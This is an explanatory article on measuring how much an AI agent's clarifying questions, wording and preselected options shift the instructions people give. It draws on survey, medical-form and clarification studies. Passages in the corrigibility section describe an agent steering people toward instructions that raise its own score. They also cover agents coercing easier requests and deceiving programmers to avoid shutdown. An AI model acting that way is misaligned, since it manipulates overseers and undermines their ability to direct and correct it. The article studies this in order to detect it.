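# Measuring how much an AI agent's clarification shifts the instructions people give

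## What does it mean for a clarifying question to shift an instruction?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. People direct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out. A request is underspecified if it leaves open a choice the agent must make to act. A clarifying question is one the agent asks before acting to settle that choice. The answer becomes part of the person's instruction, which here means everything the person tells the agent to do: the opening request, the answers to the agent's questions and any later corrections.

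Developers have agents ask clarifying questions to find out what people want, but what people say they want can depend on what someone has just asked them and how. Measuring that influence means comparing the instructions people give after a clarifying question with the instructions they would have given without it. This is hard, partly because most of the ways a question changes an instruction are good.

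Commercial assistants now routinely ask clarifying questions. ChatGPT's deep research mode, which searches the web and writes a long document, may first ask questions to confirm the user's goals, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's 2026 developer documentation describes a tool that lets its model Claude ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. Claude writes both the questions and the options. Developers who display them cannot add their own questions to the set, but they can add a field for free-text answers. In Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on the company's coding agent Claude Code, explains that answering questions in plain text had felt slow, so the team built a tool that opens a window and halts the agent until the user replies.

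Clarifying questions are a common reason for agents to stop work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 35% of the stops Claude Code made on its own were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These shares are approximate because Claude classified the stops. In all these cases, the agent that needs the answer also decides how to word the question, and often which answers to offer.

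### The old drafts

Take a person who tells an agent to "tidy the project folder". The folder contains, among much else, forty old drafts. Tidying could mean deleting them or moving them to an archive, and the request doesn't settle which. The agent can go on in at least four ways:

- It asks nothing and picks a treatment for the drafts itself.
- It asks openly: "What should I do with the old drafts?"
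- It suggests deletion: "I suggest deleting the old drafts rather than archiving them. All right?"
- It suggests archiving: "I suggest archiving the old drafts rather than deleting them. All right?"

The two suggestions name the same options and give the same facts. They differ only in which option the agent backs.

If the agent asks a clarifying question, the final instruction will almost certainly differ from the bare "tidy the project folder". Sometimes the question only brings out a detail. The person already knew that the drafts belonged in the archive but thought this too obvious to type. The instruction gets longer without any change in what the person wants.

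Much of the technical work on clarification has this case in view. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking a question $a$, after a conversation $h$, as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $y$ is an outcome, $U(y)$ is what that outcome is worth to the user, and $o$ is the user's answer. The left-hand term is the best result the agent can expect after hearing the answer, and the right-hand term is the best it can expect without asking. Suppose the agent thinks it 60% likely that the user wants the drafts archived, and that doing what the user wants is worth 1 and anything else 0. Without asking, the agent archives the drafts and expects 0.6. A truthful answer raises that to 1, so the question is worth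 0.4. If the agent would archive the drafts regardless of the answer, the question would be worth nothing.

The function $U$ stays fixed throughout, so asking teaches the agent about the user's wishes without changing them. Pranav M R and colleagues build this assumption into their training method. They take a complete description of an image, remove some of the details, and have a language model that still sees the whole description play the user. This simulated user has every answer before the first question, so questions can do little more than draw those answers out.

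People with real folders can also forget what is in them. Someone might be about to say "delete" when the agent's question makes them think about the drafts for the first time in months. They remember that one draft holds the only copy of some interview notes, so they say "archive" instead. The agent only prompted them to think, and they would surely be glad it did.

An agent can also shift an instruction by telling the person something new. A person who says "delete" may be assuming that deleted files sit in a recycle bin for a month. The agent replies that deletion is permanent in this folder, and the person switches to archiving. The agent supplied the reason for the change, but the reason was true and relevant to which option would serve the person better. A clarifying question can include such information from the start. In *Is That Clear?*, an experiment on assistants that ask questions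 before recommending something, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote a benefit and a downside into every option.

An agent can also steer a person toward an option by how it asks. Suppose the agent writes "I suggest deleting the old drafts" and the person says yes, but would have said yes just as readily to archiving them. The person hasn't learned or recalled anything, and the instruction shifted toward deletion because of the agent's wording.

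The instruction changes in all four cases, but only steering is a reason for suspicion, so zero change can't be the goal. An agent whose questions never changed an instruction would score perfectly on a naive test of influence, but its questions would be pointless.

Real questions mix these effects. "I suggest archiving, since deletion is permanent" both informs and steers. A bare suggestion can also be taken as advice, and following it may be sensible when the agent has just read the folder and the person hasn't opened it for a year. Steering doesn't have to be harmful. A push toward archiving, which people can reverse, probably saves some of them from deleting drafts they would later want. It still counts as steering, because the word describes how the instruction moved, regardless of whether the person ended up better off. Cases where the person had no settled wish about the drafts in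 the first place are harder to describe.

### The instruction as a means of control

Little is at stake in the forty drafts, but steering matters because people also use instructions to redirect an agent, stop it and correct its mistakes.

Seth Herd's *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target* argues that instruction following is already developers' main aim when they try to make AI systems safe, and that it will probably remain so for much more capable systems. Much of its appeal is that "do what the person says" seems to include "stop when the person says stop". Herd adds that such a system might need standing orders against coercing people into giving it instructions. An agent that succeeds by carrying out instructions could otherwise get people to ask for something easier instead of doing the difficult thing they asked for. To the extent that it does this, the agent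 is directing itself, even though a person approves every step.

The worry is an old one in the literature on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down even when its own goals give it a reason to resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably assist them. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds. The other requirements would be much weaker without the ban on manipulation, since a system could accept every correction and still influence what the corrections were.

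Soares and colleagues also show where the incentive to manipulate comes from. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If shutting down earns the agent too little, it does better by accepting some loss to make a press less likely, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If shutting down earns it too much, it does better by accepting some loss to get the button pressed.

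A clarifying exchange has the same three steps: the question, the answer, and the work on the folder. Suppose training has left the agent with a score of 10 for a job that ends in deletion and 7 for one that ends in archiving, perhaps because archiving takes more steps and fails more often. When the agent asks an open question, 40% of people answer "delete", and when it suggests deletion, 60% do. The suggestion then raises the agent's expected score by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points. An agent that maximises its score will suggest deletion whenever the penalty for doing so is less than 0.6 points, even though nobody set out to build a manipulative agent. The incentive would vanish if both endings scored the same. Soares and colleagues try the same fix for the button, setting the payoff for shutdown equal to the payoff the agent could get by carrying on.

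Soares and colleagues considered penalties for manipulation and thought them generally unsatisfactory, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for forms of influence that its definition of manipulation doesn't cover. In the folder example, a penalty for leading questions might forbid the words "I suggest", but the agent could still put deletion first or call the drafts "clutter". This seems to be a reason to measure what happens to people's instructions instead of relying on a list of banned phrases.

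 Counting changed instructions catches the influence of a wording whether or not anyone thought to forbid it.

The model describes idealised maximisers, and present-day assistants may have no such incentive. But a habit of wording picked up in training would shift people's answers just the same. Theory has not solved the problem either. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), researchers have made little progress since 2015 on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose systems whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Checking whether a system meets that objective requires distinguishing people guiding the system from the system guiding people, and formal measures of influence try to capture this difference.

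### Total effect and framing effect

Two useful comparisons can give very different results. The total effect is the difference between the instructions people give with and without clarification. The framing effect is the difference between the instructions they give under two frames of the same question. A frame is a feature of how the agent asks, such as the wording, the order of the options or a suggested option, that has no bearing on which answer serves the person better. In the folder example, comparing an open question with no question gives a total effect, and comparing a suggestion to delete with a suggestion to archive gives a framing effect.

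The silent agent poses a small puzzle, because "tidy the project folder" contains no wish about drafts to compare with anything. Researchers can't simply ask for one, since that would be a clarifying question. They can let the agent work on a copy of the folder and count what people tell it to put right afterwards. (The result will then depend on what the silent agent does by default.) Suppose such an experiment produced these invented figures:

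| What the agent does | People whose final instruction has the drafts deleted |
|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 40% |
| Asks openly | 30% |
| Suggests deletion | 41% |
| Suggests archiving | 22% |

Asking openly lowered deletion by ten percentage points, perhaps because people remembered things worth keeping, and suggesting deletion raised it by eleven points from there. Comparing only silence with the suggestion of deletion would show a total effect of one point, which might make the question seem to have almost no effect. The framing effect between the two suggestions is 19 points. A large total effect can also occur with no framing effect. For example, if both suggestions came with a warning that deletion is permanent, deletion might fall to 10% under each.

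The framing effect is the better evidence of steering. Both suggestions make people think about the drafts and give them the same facts, so what people recall or learn should be about the same in both groups. But the comparison can't show which group came closer to what its members wanted. It also doesn't detect any influence that the two versions share. For example, both suggestions presuppose that the drafts have to leave the folder, and a person who would have liked them to stay may never say so.

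A total effect includes everything that comes with asking. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, an assistant asked 90 people two questions before answering and answered another 90 at once. People accepted 60% of the answers unchanged after questions and 46% without them. But after asking, the assistant fitted its answers to the preferences people had stated, while without questions it chose at random on those points. The 14-point gap therefore includes the effect of the better fit as well as any effect the exchange had on people's readiness to object.

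Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a question, so they randomly assign each participant to one version of the agent's behaviour, called an arm of the experiment. This spreads careful people, hurried people and habitual deleters about evenly across the arms, so a difference in instructions too large to be luck must come from what the agent did. Comparing users whom an agent happened to ask with users it didn't ask can't establish this, because the two groups may have differed already. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so the users it asked would tend to have more complex tasks.

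## Do people ask for something different after an agent has asked for clarification?

People probably do ask for something different after an agent has asked for clarification, but hardly anyone has measured this directly. Most experiments on clarifying questions measure later effects, such as how people judge the agent's work or how often they correct it, and the results are mixed. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) saw no change in people's preferences after the language model GPT-4 had questioned them. Zheng and colleagues found that people corrected an assistant less often after it had asked them something. How strong the evidence is in either case depends on which groups the researchers compared.

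### Comparing people with others and with themselves

The simplest design compares two groups of people, one whose agent asks about the old drafts and one whose agent doesn't. Nobody has to mention the drafts before the agent does, so the exchange can run as it would in ordinary use. But the comparison gives only an average effect, so it doesn't show which people the question influenced. If the question moved equal numbers toward deletion and toward archiving, the two groups would look identical.

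Separate groups also have to be large, because people differ so much to begin with. If a share $p_1$ of one group and a share $p_2$ of the other ask for deletion, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. Both are common standards in psychology and medicine. Detecting a shift from 45% to 55% takes about 390 people per arm, and a shift half that size takes nearly 1,600.

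Alternatively, researchers can have each person write down what they want before the agent asks its question, then say again what they want afterward. The researchers can then see who switched and ask them why. They also need far fewer participants, because they compare each person's two instructions instead of comparing different people. Suppose an open question lowers the share who want deletion from 40% to 30%, with 14% of people switching from deletion to archiving and 4% switching the other way. A before-and-after study could detect this with about 140 people, while a study with two separate groups would need about 700 in total.

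Some people would have changed their request without being asked a question, just because they had a few more minutes to think. A control group whose members make their request twice, with no question in between, shows how many people do this.

The effect of the first statement is harder to deal with. If the researchers ask what should happen to the drafts, they have asked the clarifying question themselves, and the agent merely repeats it. If they ask only for a full description of a tidy folder, many people will leave out the drafts, so there will be nothing to compare the later answer with. People also overestimate how complete such descriptions are. Li and colleagues had participants write a paragraph about the online articles they like to read. On average, participants rated its coverage of what mattered to them at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing some actual articles and 3.9 afterward.

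Writing something down can also change what the person says next. Someone who has typed "delete them" may stick to it to look consistent, and the question will then seem to have less influence than it would have had otherwise. Or the writing may remind the person of the interview notes in one of the drafts before the agent's question can do so.

The psychologist Richard Solomon described a design in 1949 that measures this side effect. The Solomon design has four groups. Two of them state their wishes first and two don't, and within each pair one group then gets the question and the other doesn't. With invented figures for the folder, the results might look like this:

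| People who want the drafts deleted | Agent asks nothing | Agent asks openly | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement beforehand | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Statement beforehand | 31% | 29% | −2 points |

Here the writing alone lowered deletion from 40% to 31%, nearly as much as the agent's question did. A before-and-after study includes only the people in the bottom row, so it would find that asking lowers deletion by two points. That would be a poor estimate of the effect in ordinary use, where people type a short request and have written nothing else.

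The drawback is that this design needs many participants. To establish that ten points and two points differ, researchers have to estimate all four percentages well, and the errors add up. By the same standards as before, this example would take over 1,000 people in each of the four groups, though a larger distortion could be detected with fewer. Even a very large Solomon experiment can't show which row is closer to what people want, since those who wrote first may have given the matter more thought.

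None of the experiments on clarifying questions described below had all four groups.

### Judgments after questions from GPT-4

Li and colleagues tested whether a language model can find out what people want by asking them, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). Their 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they wanted to read, when it is morally permissible to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like email addresses. Each combination of subject and method had about 20 to 30 people.

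Most participants spent five minutes responding to GPT-4. Depending on their group, they answered yes-or-no questions, answered open-ended questions, or judged examples it had made up. Others had up to five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences, and a smaller group labelled existing news articles. Everyone then answered yes-or-no test questions, such as whether they would read a certain article. GPT-4's task was to predict those answers from each person's earlier responses.

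Questioning changed what people told the model. In most of the settings, GPT-4 predicted a person's answers better from a question-and-answer transcript than from a paragraph the person had written, so by this measure people gave more informative instructions when they were asked questions. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three subjects, although the groups were too small to confirm this for the loaf of bread.

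Li and colleagues also checked whether the questioning had changed the preferences themselves. For each test item, they plotted the share of paragraph writers who answered yes against the share of questioned people who did. If questioning had no influence, the points should lie along the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The points did fall close to the diagonal, and the researchers conclude in the plot's caption that elicitation by a language model "does not shift human preferences".

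That is more than the plot can support. Li and colleagues judged it by eye and report no statistical test, and the groups were small. For groups of unequal size $n_1$ and $n_2$, the smallest difference that a study will detect on a single yes-or-no item four times out of five is about

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

where $p$ is the share who answer yes. For articles and for the loaf of bread, 30 paragraph writers stood against just over 90 questioned people, and with $p$ at one half this gives 29 percentage points. For email addresses there were 26 against 58, which gives 33 points. A real shift of ten points on one item would have escaped a proper test about five times out of six.

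Looking at many items together helps detect the influence of questioning if it pushes all the answers in the same direction, for example by making people more permissive about theft in general. The whole cloud of points would then sit on one side of the diagonal. It helps much less if the influence depends on the topic, which is quite possible because GPT-4 wrote new questions for each participant. One person got a question about yoga and mental health and might have come to like health articles a little more, while another got a question about politics.

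The comparison group makes the result even harder to interpret. The paragraph writers had also just described their preferences in as much detail as they could, and they knew that test items would follow. In Solomon's scheme, the study has a group that wrote without getting questions and a group that got questions without writing, but no group that did neither. If five minutes of thinking about bread theft changes people's views, it may have changed them in both groups, and the points would still lie along the diagonal.

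The questioned participants could also look back at the conversation while they judged the test items. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition where it conflicted with their earlier answers, but couldn't verify that they did. If any participants copied their earlier answers, the question's influence on those answers would have carried over to their judgments.

The check makes a large, general change unlikely. People who spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions didn't end up with views widely different from those of the paragraph writers. Smaller shifts, of the size a question's wording might plausibly cause, are still possible.

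### Corrections after a question

Zheng and colleagues studied how people decide whether to use an assistant's answer after receiving it. Participants pressed a button to send an opening request that the researchers had written, so the experiment can't show whether clarifying questions change what people ask for at the outset, though later corrections are also instructions.

Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday situations from a set of six, which included buying earbuds, planning a trip to New York and choosing an apartment. A short brief listed the requirements. Each situation involved three decisions, and each decision combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the brief left open. In one situation, for example, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week, but the brief didn't say whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone else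 do it.

In the arm with questions, the assistant asked about two of the three matters of taste and settled the third at random. In the other arm, it settled all three at random. The assistant took its answers from paragraphs the researchers had prepared, and two of the three answers each person saw broke one requirement. For example, a person who had chosen to fit the lock themselves might read a plan that followed this choice but used a lock that takes two weeks to arrive.

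Participants could accept an answer as it stood or mark paragraphs and write what they would ask the assistant to change. Those whom the assistant had questioned accepted more answers, including faulty ones. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers, compared with 39% among people who got no questions. For faultless answers, the figures were 76% and 61%.

The group asked for clarification also spent less time reading each answer before judging it, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for the other group. The gap was nearly as wide for answers without faults, so it can't come only from the other group pausing over errors. Familiarity may explain some of it, since people who have just chosen between two ways of fitting a lock will read about lock fitting faster.

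Two coders sorted the 254 change requests by content, without seeing each other's work. A single request could fall under several headings.

| What the request did | Answers that drew it, no questions | Answers that drew it, two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Any request at all | 54% | 40% |
| Named the planted fault | 26% | 20% |
| Asked for another option as a matter of taste | 19% | 11% |
| Asked for information, reasons or more options | 16% | 11% |
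| Asked the assistant to check a requirement | 3% | 3% |
| Objected to a fault that wasn't there | 1% | 1% |

Only the differences in the total and in requests about taste were statistically significant. The drop in requests about taste is the intended effect of clarification, since someone who has already told the assistant that they want to fit the lock themselves doesn't have to ask for it afterwards.

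More worryingly, people's requests were less likely to name a fault when it lay in a matter the assistant had asked about. They named the fault in 23% of those cases, compared with 37% when it lay in the matter the assistant hadn't asked about and 38% among people who got no questions. The participants who were questioned also accepted more of the answers whose fault lay in a matter the assistant had raised (60%, against 43% of the others). It seems that people checked answers about as well as usual, except on the points they had just discussed.

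Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a completed exchange makes a matter feel settled. Once the assistant has asked a question and seems to have listened to the answer, there seems to be little reason to go over the lock installation again. Participants who were asked questions did feel that the assistant understood them better, and they felt less need to double-check its plans, although they didn't report trusting it more than the other participants did. The second explanation is that people are less critical of a paragraph that suits them, and one built on their own answers usually does.

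The experiment can't separate these explanations, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could separate them by adding an arm in which the assistant asks nothing and instead uses tastes that people gave in a questionnaire a week earlier. If people in that arm overlooked just as many faults, the good fit to their tastes would be the cause, but if they overlooked fewer, something about the exchange itself would be making them less careful. The distinction matters to an agent's developers because they wouldn't want to give up a good fit, which is the reason for asking, but a reminder to check the requirements might correct a false sense that a matter is settled.

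Either way, the questions didn't push anyone toward a particular product, because each one gave a benefit and a drawback for both options. People's readiness to object to the assistant's work did change, and comparing only which options they chose would miss that.

At the end of the study, the researchers also pointed out each planted fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had left the faulty paragraph unmarked in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the fault, and in 90% of the cases where they said they had only suspected something was wrong. Such reports after the fact aren't fully reliable, but they suggest that people leave a good deal uncorrected that they don't agree with, and so that corrections understate what people want changed. In the folder example, counting corrections was the only way to learn what people wanted from a silent agent.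 That count will be too low, and if questions make people correct less, it will be even lower in the arm with questions.

Participants had little reason to be thorough, because the requirements came from a brief and they would not receive a lock. People might check work on their own files more closely, although they would also have more of it to check.

### Documents and search queries

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, avoided the fixed opening text by inviting people to request any short document. Requests included an email to repair a friendship that had ended in a fight 20 years earlier and a divorce letter to a cat. A language model asked three questions about each request, then wrote one document from the request and the answers and another from the request alone. People saw the two documents side by side in random order.

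In Tix, people preferred the document that used their answers in 41 of 71 cases and the other one in 25, with five ties. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People could then refine either document with further instructions. In the 36 cases where they did, they preferred the document that used their answers in 18 and the other one in 13, with five ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A few rounds of correction may work about as well as answering questions at the start, but 36 cases were too few for Tix to detect a moderate difference.

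This study compared two documents, not instructions given with and without clarification. Everyone had answered the questions before judging either version. If answering changed what a person wanted, the person judged both documents by the new wishes, and the one written from the original request alone would look worse. Participants' comments suggest that some people did judge this way. *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024), the longer account of the work, quotes one who complained that the document written without the answers didn't reflect them enough. The preference for the document written with the answers therefore fits two explanations equally well. The questions may have brought out what people already wanted, or they may have given people new wishes that only that document could satisfy.

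Some evidence suggests that new wishes played a part. About three quarters of the participants agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. Tix had designed the questions to do this after a disappointing pilot study, in which eight people gave almost identical ratings to documents written with and without their answers. The pilot participants saw no use in being asked for things like the name of their organisation, which they could fill in later, but they liked questions that made them think. So Tix changed the model's instructions to ask for thought-provoking questions and for tips that the user might not have considered. Fewer people would presumably agree if an agent only asked them which of two folders to use.

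Web search suits this question because every query is a short instruction and the search engine records them all. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people search tasks, such as finding out about the city of Bellevue, Washington, before a holiday there. One group used a plain search page. The other had a panel above the results that asked clarifying questions with clickable answers. People without the panel made an average of 1.8 queries per session, totaling 6.8 words. Sessions with questions averaged about six queries, totaling 20 words.

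Much of this threefold gap probably comes from how the system worked rather than from people giving more instructions. When someone clicked on an answer, the system added it to the query and submitted the longer version, so a click could look like a new, wordier query. The averages for the panel also cover only sessions with at least two questions, and a second question appeared only after the person had searched again or clicked on an answer. They therefore leave out anyone who found what they needed on the first attempt, while the group with the plain page includes everyone. The number of queries also doesn't measure whether people ended up looking for something different.

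The search experiments are more useful for showing how much depends on the question. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that good questions improved people's searches and their satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did enough harm that people might be better off without any. In the experiment with 89 people, a good question for the Bellevue task was which Bellevue the person meant, and a poor one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

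A poor clarifying question seems to affect later queries as well as the one it interrupts. Zou and colleagues scored how well each page of results ranked the relevant material, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the panel showed a good question, the results scored 0.41 on average if the previous question had also been good and 0.30 if it had been poor. They suggest that people write better queries after a good question. The scores varied a great deal from one search to the next, so the difference needs confirming. If it is confirmed, a question can change later instructions unrelated to its answer, and an experiment that records only the answer will underestimate the question's influence.

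### The missing experiment

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that lets people ask an agent for what they want, has the agent question only some of them, and compares the instructions the two groups give. The closest was an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which the opening request was fixed.

Such a study would have to solve a problem that the others could avoid. Someone must read the final instructions from both arms and decide what each person asked for, preferably without knowing which arm the person was in. This is difficult because answers to clarifying questions reveal the arm. For example, "The second one, please" makes sense only after a question. The researchers would first have to rewrite each exchange as a plain description of the outcome the person requested, such as "drafts archived, everything else left in place".

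Researchers would also need to decide how to count people who never mention the drafts. People who are asked about the drafts nearly always say something about them, but many who aren't asked never bring them up. Treating that silence as agreement with whatever the agent did would record the agent's default as the person's preference. It would be safer to count "didn't mention the drafts" as a separate outcome, and to ask a random sample of these people about the drafts once they have finished.

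Coders should be able to classify the instructions reliably, at least for simple tasks. Zheng and colleagues' two coders, working independently, gave exactly the same codes to 94% of the requests. Recruiting enough participants should also be affordable. Zheng and colleagues paid each participant £3.20. At that rate, the 780 people needed to detect a ten-point shift between two arms would cost about £2,500.

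## How much do the wording and the offered options change the answer?

Wording and offered options can change the answer a lot, judging by research on surveys, medical forms and eyewitness interviews. In one survey experiment, about 2% of people named any of four national problems unprompted, but 60% chose one of the four when an interviewer listed them. Seriously ill patients were much more likely to choose comfort over a longer life when that choice was already marked on the form. There is far less evidence about AI agents, and none of the experiments below has an agent ask the same question in different ways to people who actually want something done.

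In this kind of design, everyone gets a question, and the researchers vary how they ask it. This avoids most of the problems with a silent comparison group, because nobody has to guess what silence means and few answers reveal which arm a person was in. But the design measures only the framing effect, not the total effect.

### Changing one feature at a time

Survey researchers have studied the features of questions for decades. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, review work on open and closed questions, the order of the alternatives, the offer of a middle alternative and acquiescence, which is people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. For the old drafts, five features seem worth varying:

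| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Open question or fixed list | "What should I do with the old drafts?" | "Should I delete the old drafts or archive them?" |
| Options on the list | Delete or archive | Delete, archive or leave in place |
| Order | Delete or archive | Archive or delete |
| Suggested or preselected option | A window with "Delete" already ticked | A window with "Archive" already ticked |
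| Presupposition | "Which of the old drafts should I delete?" | "Should I delete any of the old drafts?" |

An assumption built into the question is the easiest wording effect to overlook. Someone who reads "Which of the old drafts should I delete?" may answer "everything from before March" without considering whether to delete any.

Comparing two arms that differ in only one feature isolates the effect of that feature. But testing the features separately takes a new pair of arms each time, and it can't show whether two features strengthen each other. A factorial design tests several features together by crossing them. Suppose the agent opens a window with two options, and the researchers vary which option comes first and which one is already ticked. These invented figures give the share of people who have the drafts deleted:

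| | "Delete" ticked | "Archive" ticked |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete" listed first | 44% | 26% |
| "Archive" listed first | 36% | 22% |

The columns show the effect of which option is ticked. Deletion averages 40% with "Delete" ticked and 24% with "Archive" ticked, a difference of 16 points. The rows show the effect of order, where the averages are 35% and 29%, a difference of six points. Each participant counts toward both comparisons, so the design needs fewer people than two separate experiments would. By the standards used earlier for sample sizes, detecting the 16-point difference takes about 130 people per column, and detecting the six-point difference takes about 950 per row.

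A researcher who ran only the top left and bottom right cells would find a difference of 22 points but couldn't tell how much of it came from the tick and how much from the order. The tick and the order also interact, since the tick shifts the result by 18 points when "Delete" comes first and 14 when "Archive" does. Detecting this 4-point interaction would take over 16,000 people, so most studies will only be able to test for large interactions.

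*End-of-Life Preferences* (Hodges, Stoyanova and Galizzi, 2023) randomly gave 801 people in the UK one of two forms for instructions about their medical care. One form asked them to refuse treatment, as UK forms typically do, while the other offered a more neutral choice between comfort and a longer life, as US forms do. The study used a factorial design, also varying whether people first saw information about COVID-19. That information isn't a frame in the sense used here, because it could give people a reason to choose differently.

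### Keeping the facts the same

Suppose the window with "Delete" ticked also mentions that the drafts take up two gigabytes, and the window with "Archive" ticked doesn't. If more people delete in the first case, some of them may have wanted to free up the space. The experiment can't separate these people from those who accepted the ticked option, so both windows have to include the same facts.

Matching the two arms takes more than copying sentences between them, because a list of options also tells people what the agent can do. Someone who gets the open question may not know that the agent can archive files, and might have asked for that if they had known. Researchers could show everyone the same notice beforehand, such as "I can delete files, archive them or leave them where they are", and vary only the question that follows. But the notice itself works much like a list, so the experiment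 will probably understate how much a list affects people who haven't seen such a notice.

Suggestions pose a similar problem, because people may take a box the agent has already ticked as advice. To check this, a study could add an arm in which the agent says it ticked the box at random. If the tick then lost most of its effect, people had probably been taking it as advice. If the effect stayed, it would seem more likely that people were leaving the box ticked to save themselves the effort of deciding.

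### Options on a list

The survey experiment with the four national problems comes from Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott's *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). Interviewers asked some Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They read others a list of four problems that people rarely bring up, but let them name a different one: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. Of those who got the open question, 2.4% named one of the four, compared with 60% of those who heard the list. The share who named the quality of public schools was about 1% with the open question and 32% with the list.

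Letting people name something else did little to reduce the list's effect. The free-text field that developers can add to Claude's multiple-choice questions may therefore do little too, because many people will probably still pick a listed option. However, Schuman and Scott chose unpopular options on purpose, so their result is closer to a worst case. An agent that lists the treatments most people already want should distort the answers much less.

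Open questions have their own bias. Schuman and Scott also asked people about the most important national or world events and changes of the previous 50 years. About 1% named the invention of the computer without prompting, and about 30% picked it from a list. The open question probably made people think of wars and assassinations, and they agreed that the computer mattered once it was mentioned. It's unlikely that the list misled all of them. Similarly, "What should I do with the old drafts?" invites people to name an action, so those who want the drafts left where they are may not think to say so. The gap between the answers to an open question and a list therefore shows how much the form matters, but not which form gets closer to what people want.

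### A choice already marked

*Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) tested whether preselected options change the instructions people give about their own care. The study recruited 132 outpatients with incurable chest diseases and gave each an advance directive, a legal document recording what care a person wants if they become too ill to decide. One version had comfort already marked as the overall goal, another had life extension marked, and a standard version had nothing marked. All three offered the same options. Patients who disagreed with a mark could cross it out and initial a different choice.

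The researchers analyzed the forms of the 94 patients who completed one:

| Patients' choice | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Life extension marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort as the overall goal | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| No feeding tube | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| No cardiopulmonary resuscitation | 42% | 32% | 20% |

The 34-point gap in the top row is too large to be due to chance, but it is less clear how much of it comes from the mark, because marked options always came first on the form. The standard form also listed comfort first, so comparing it with the comfort version isolates the effect of the mark. That gap is 16 points, and the percentages imply that only 26 and 33 people completed those two forms, so it could well be due to chance. The version with life extension marked changed both the mark and the order, as happens between opposite corners of the factorial table. The study is therefore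 good evidence that the form influenced patients, but weaker evidence that the mark alone did.

More than a quarter of the patients did not return a completed form. Counting all of them as not having chosen comfort reduces the gap between the two marked versions from 34 points to 19. Halpern and colleagues consider this count heavily biased toward finding no effect, since some of those patients surely did prefer comfort.

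Patients had some reason not to take the mark as a doctor's recommendation. The researchers told them at the start that chance would decide which type of form they got, and that every type let them choose or decline the same treatments. Patients learned exactly how the forms differed only after returning them, when a researcher phoned to explain the design, read their choices back and ask whether they wanted to change anything. Of the 95 people who had returned a form, two wanted to reconsider, but neither changed a decision about care. One only named a different person to make decisions for him, and the other never sent in a new form.

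Random assignment should have made the groups much alike to begin with, and people in each group stood by choices that the form had influenced. Many of them would presumably have stood by a different choice if they had received a different form, so keeping a choice doesn't show that they had wanted it all along. Changing it also took some work, because a valid form needed the signatures of two witnesses or a notary. An agent could likewise explain how it had phrased its question and offer to let the person change their answer, but this study gives little reason to expect that the offer would undo the influence.

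Preselection also changed people's choices in other studies. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives* (2023), a study of Chinese cancer patients, 66.0% chose life-extending care when the form had it preselected, compared with 32.6% when the form had comfort preselected. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), a trial with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics, found that preselected options altered patients' choices without changing clinical outcomes. The unchanged outcomes offer little reassurance about agents, because many things besides a form affect what happens in a hospital, whereas an agent that gets the answer "delete" can delete the drafts at once.

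### Leading questions

In the classic experiment on how leading questions affect memory, Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going when they "smashed into" each other. Other participants read "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" instead. Average estimates ranged from about 32 miles per hour for "contacted" to 41 for "smashed". A week later, those who had read "smashed" were more likely to report broken glass, though there had been none.

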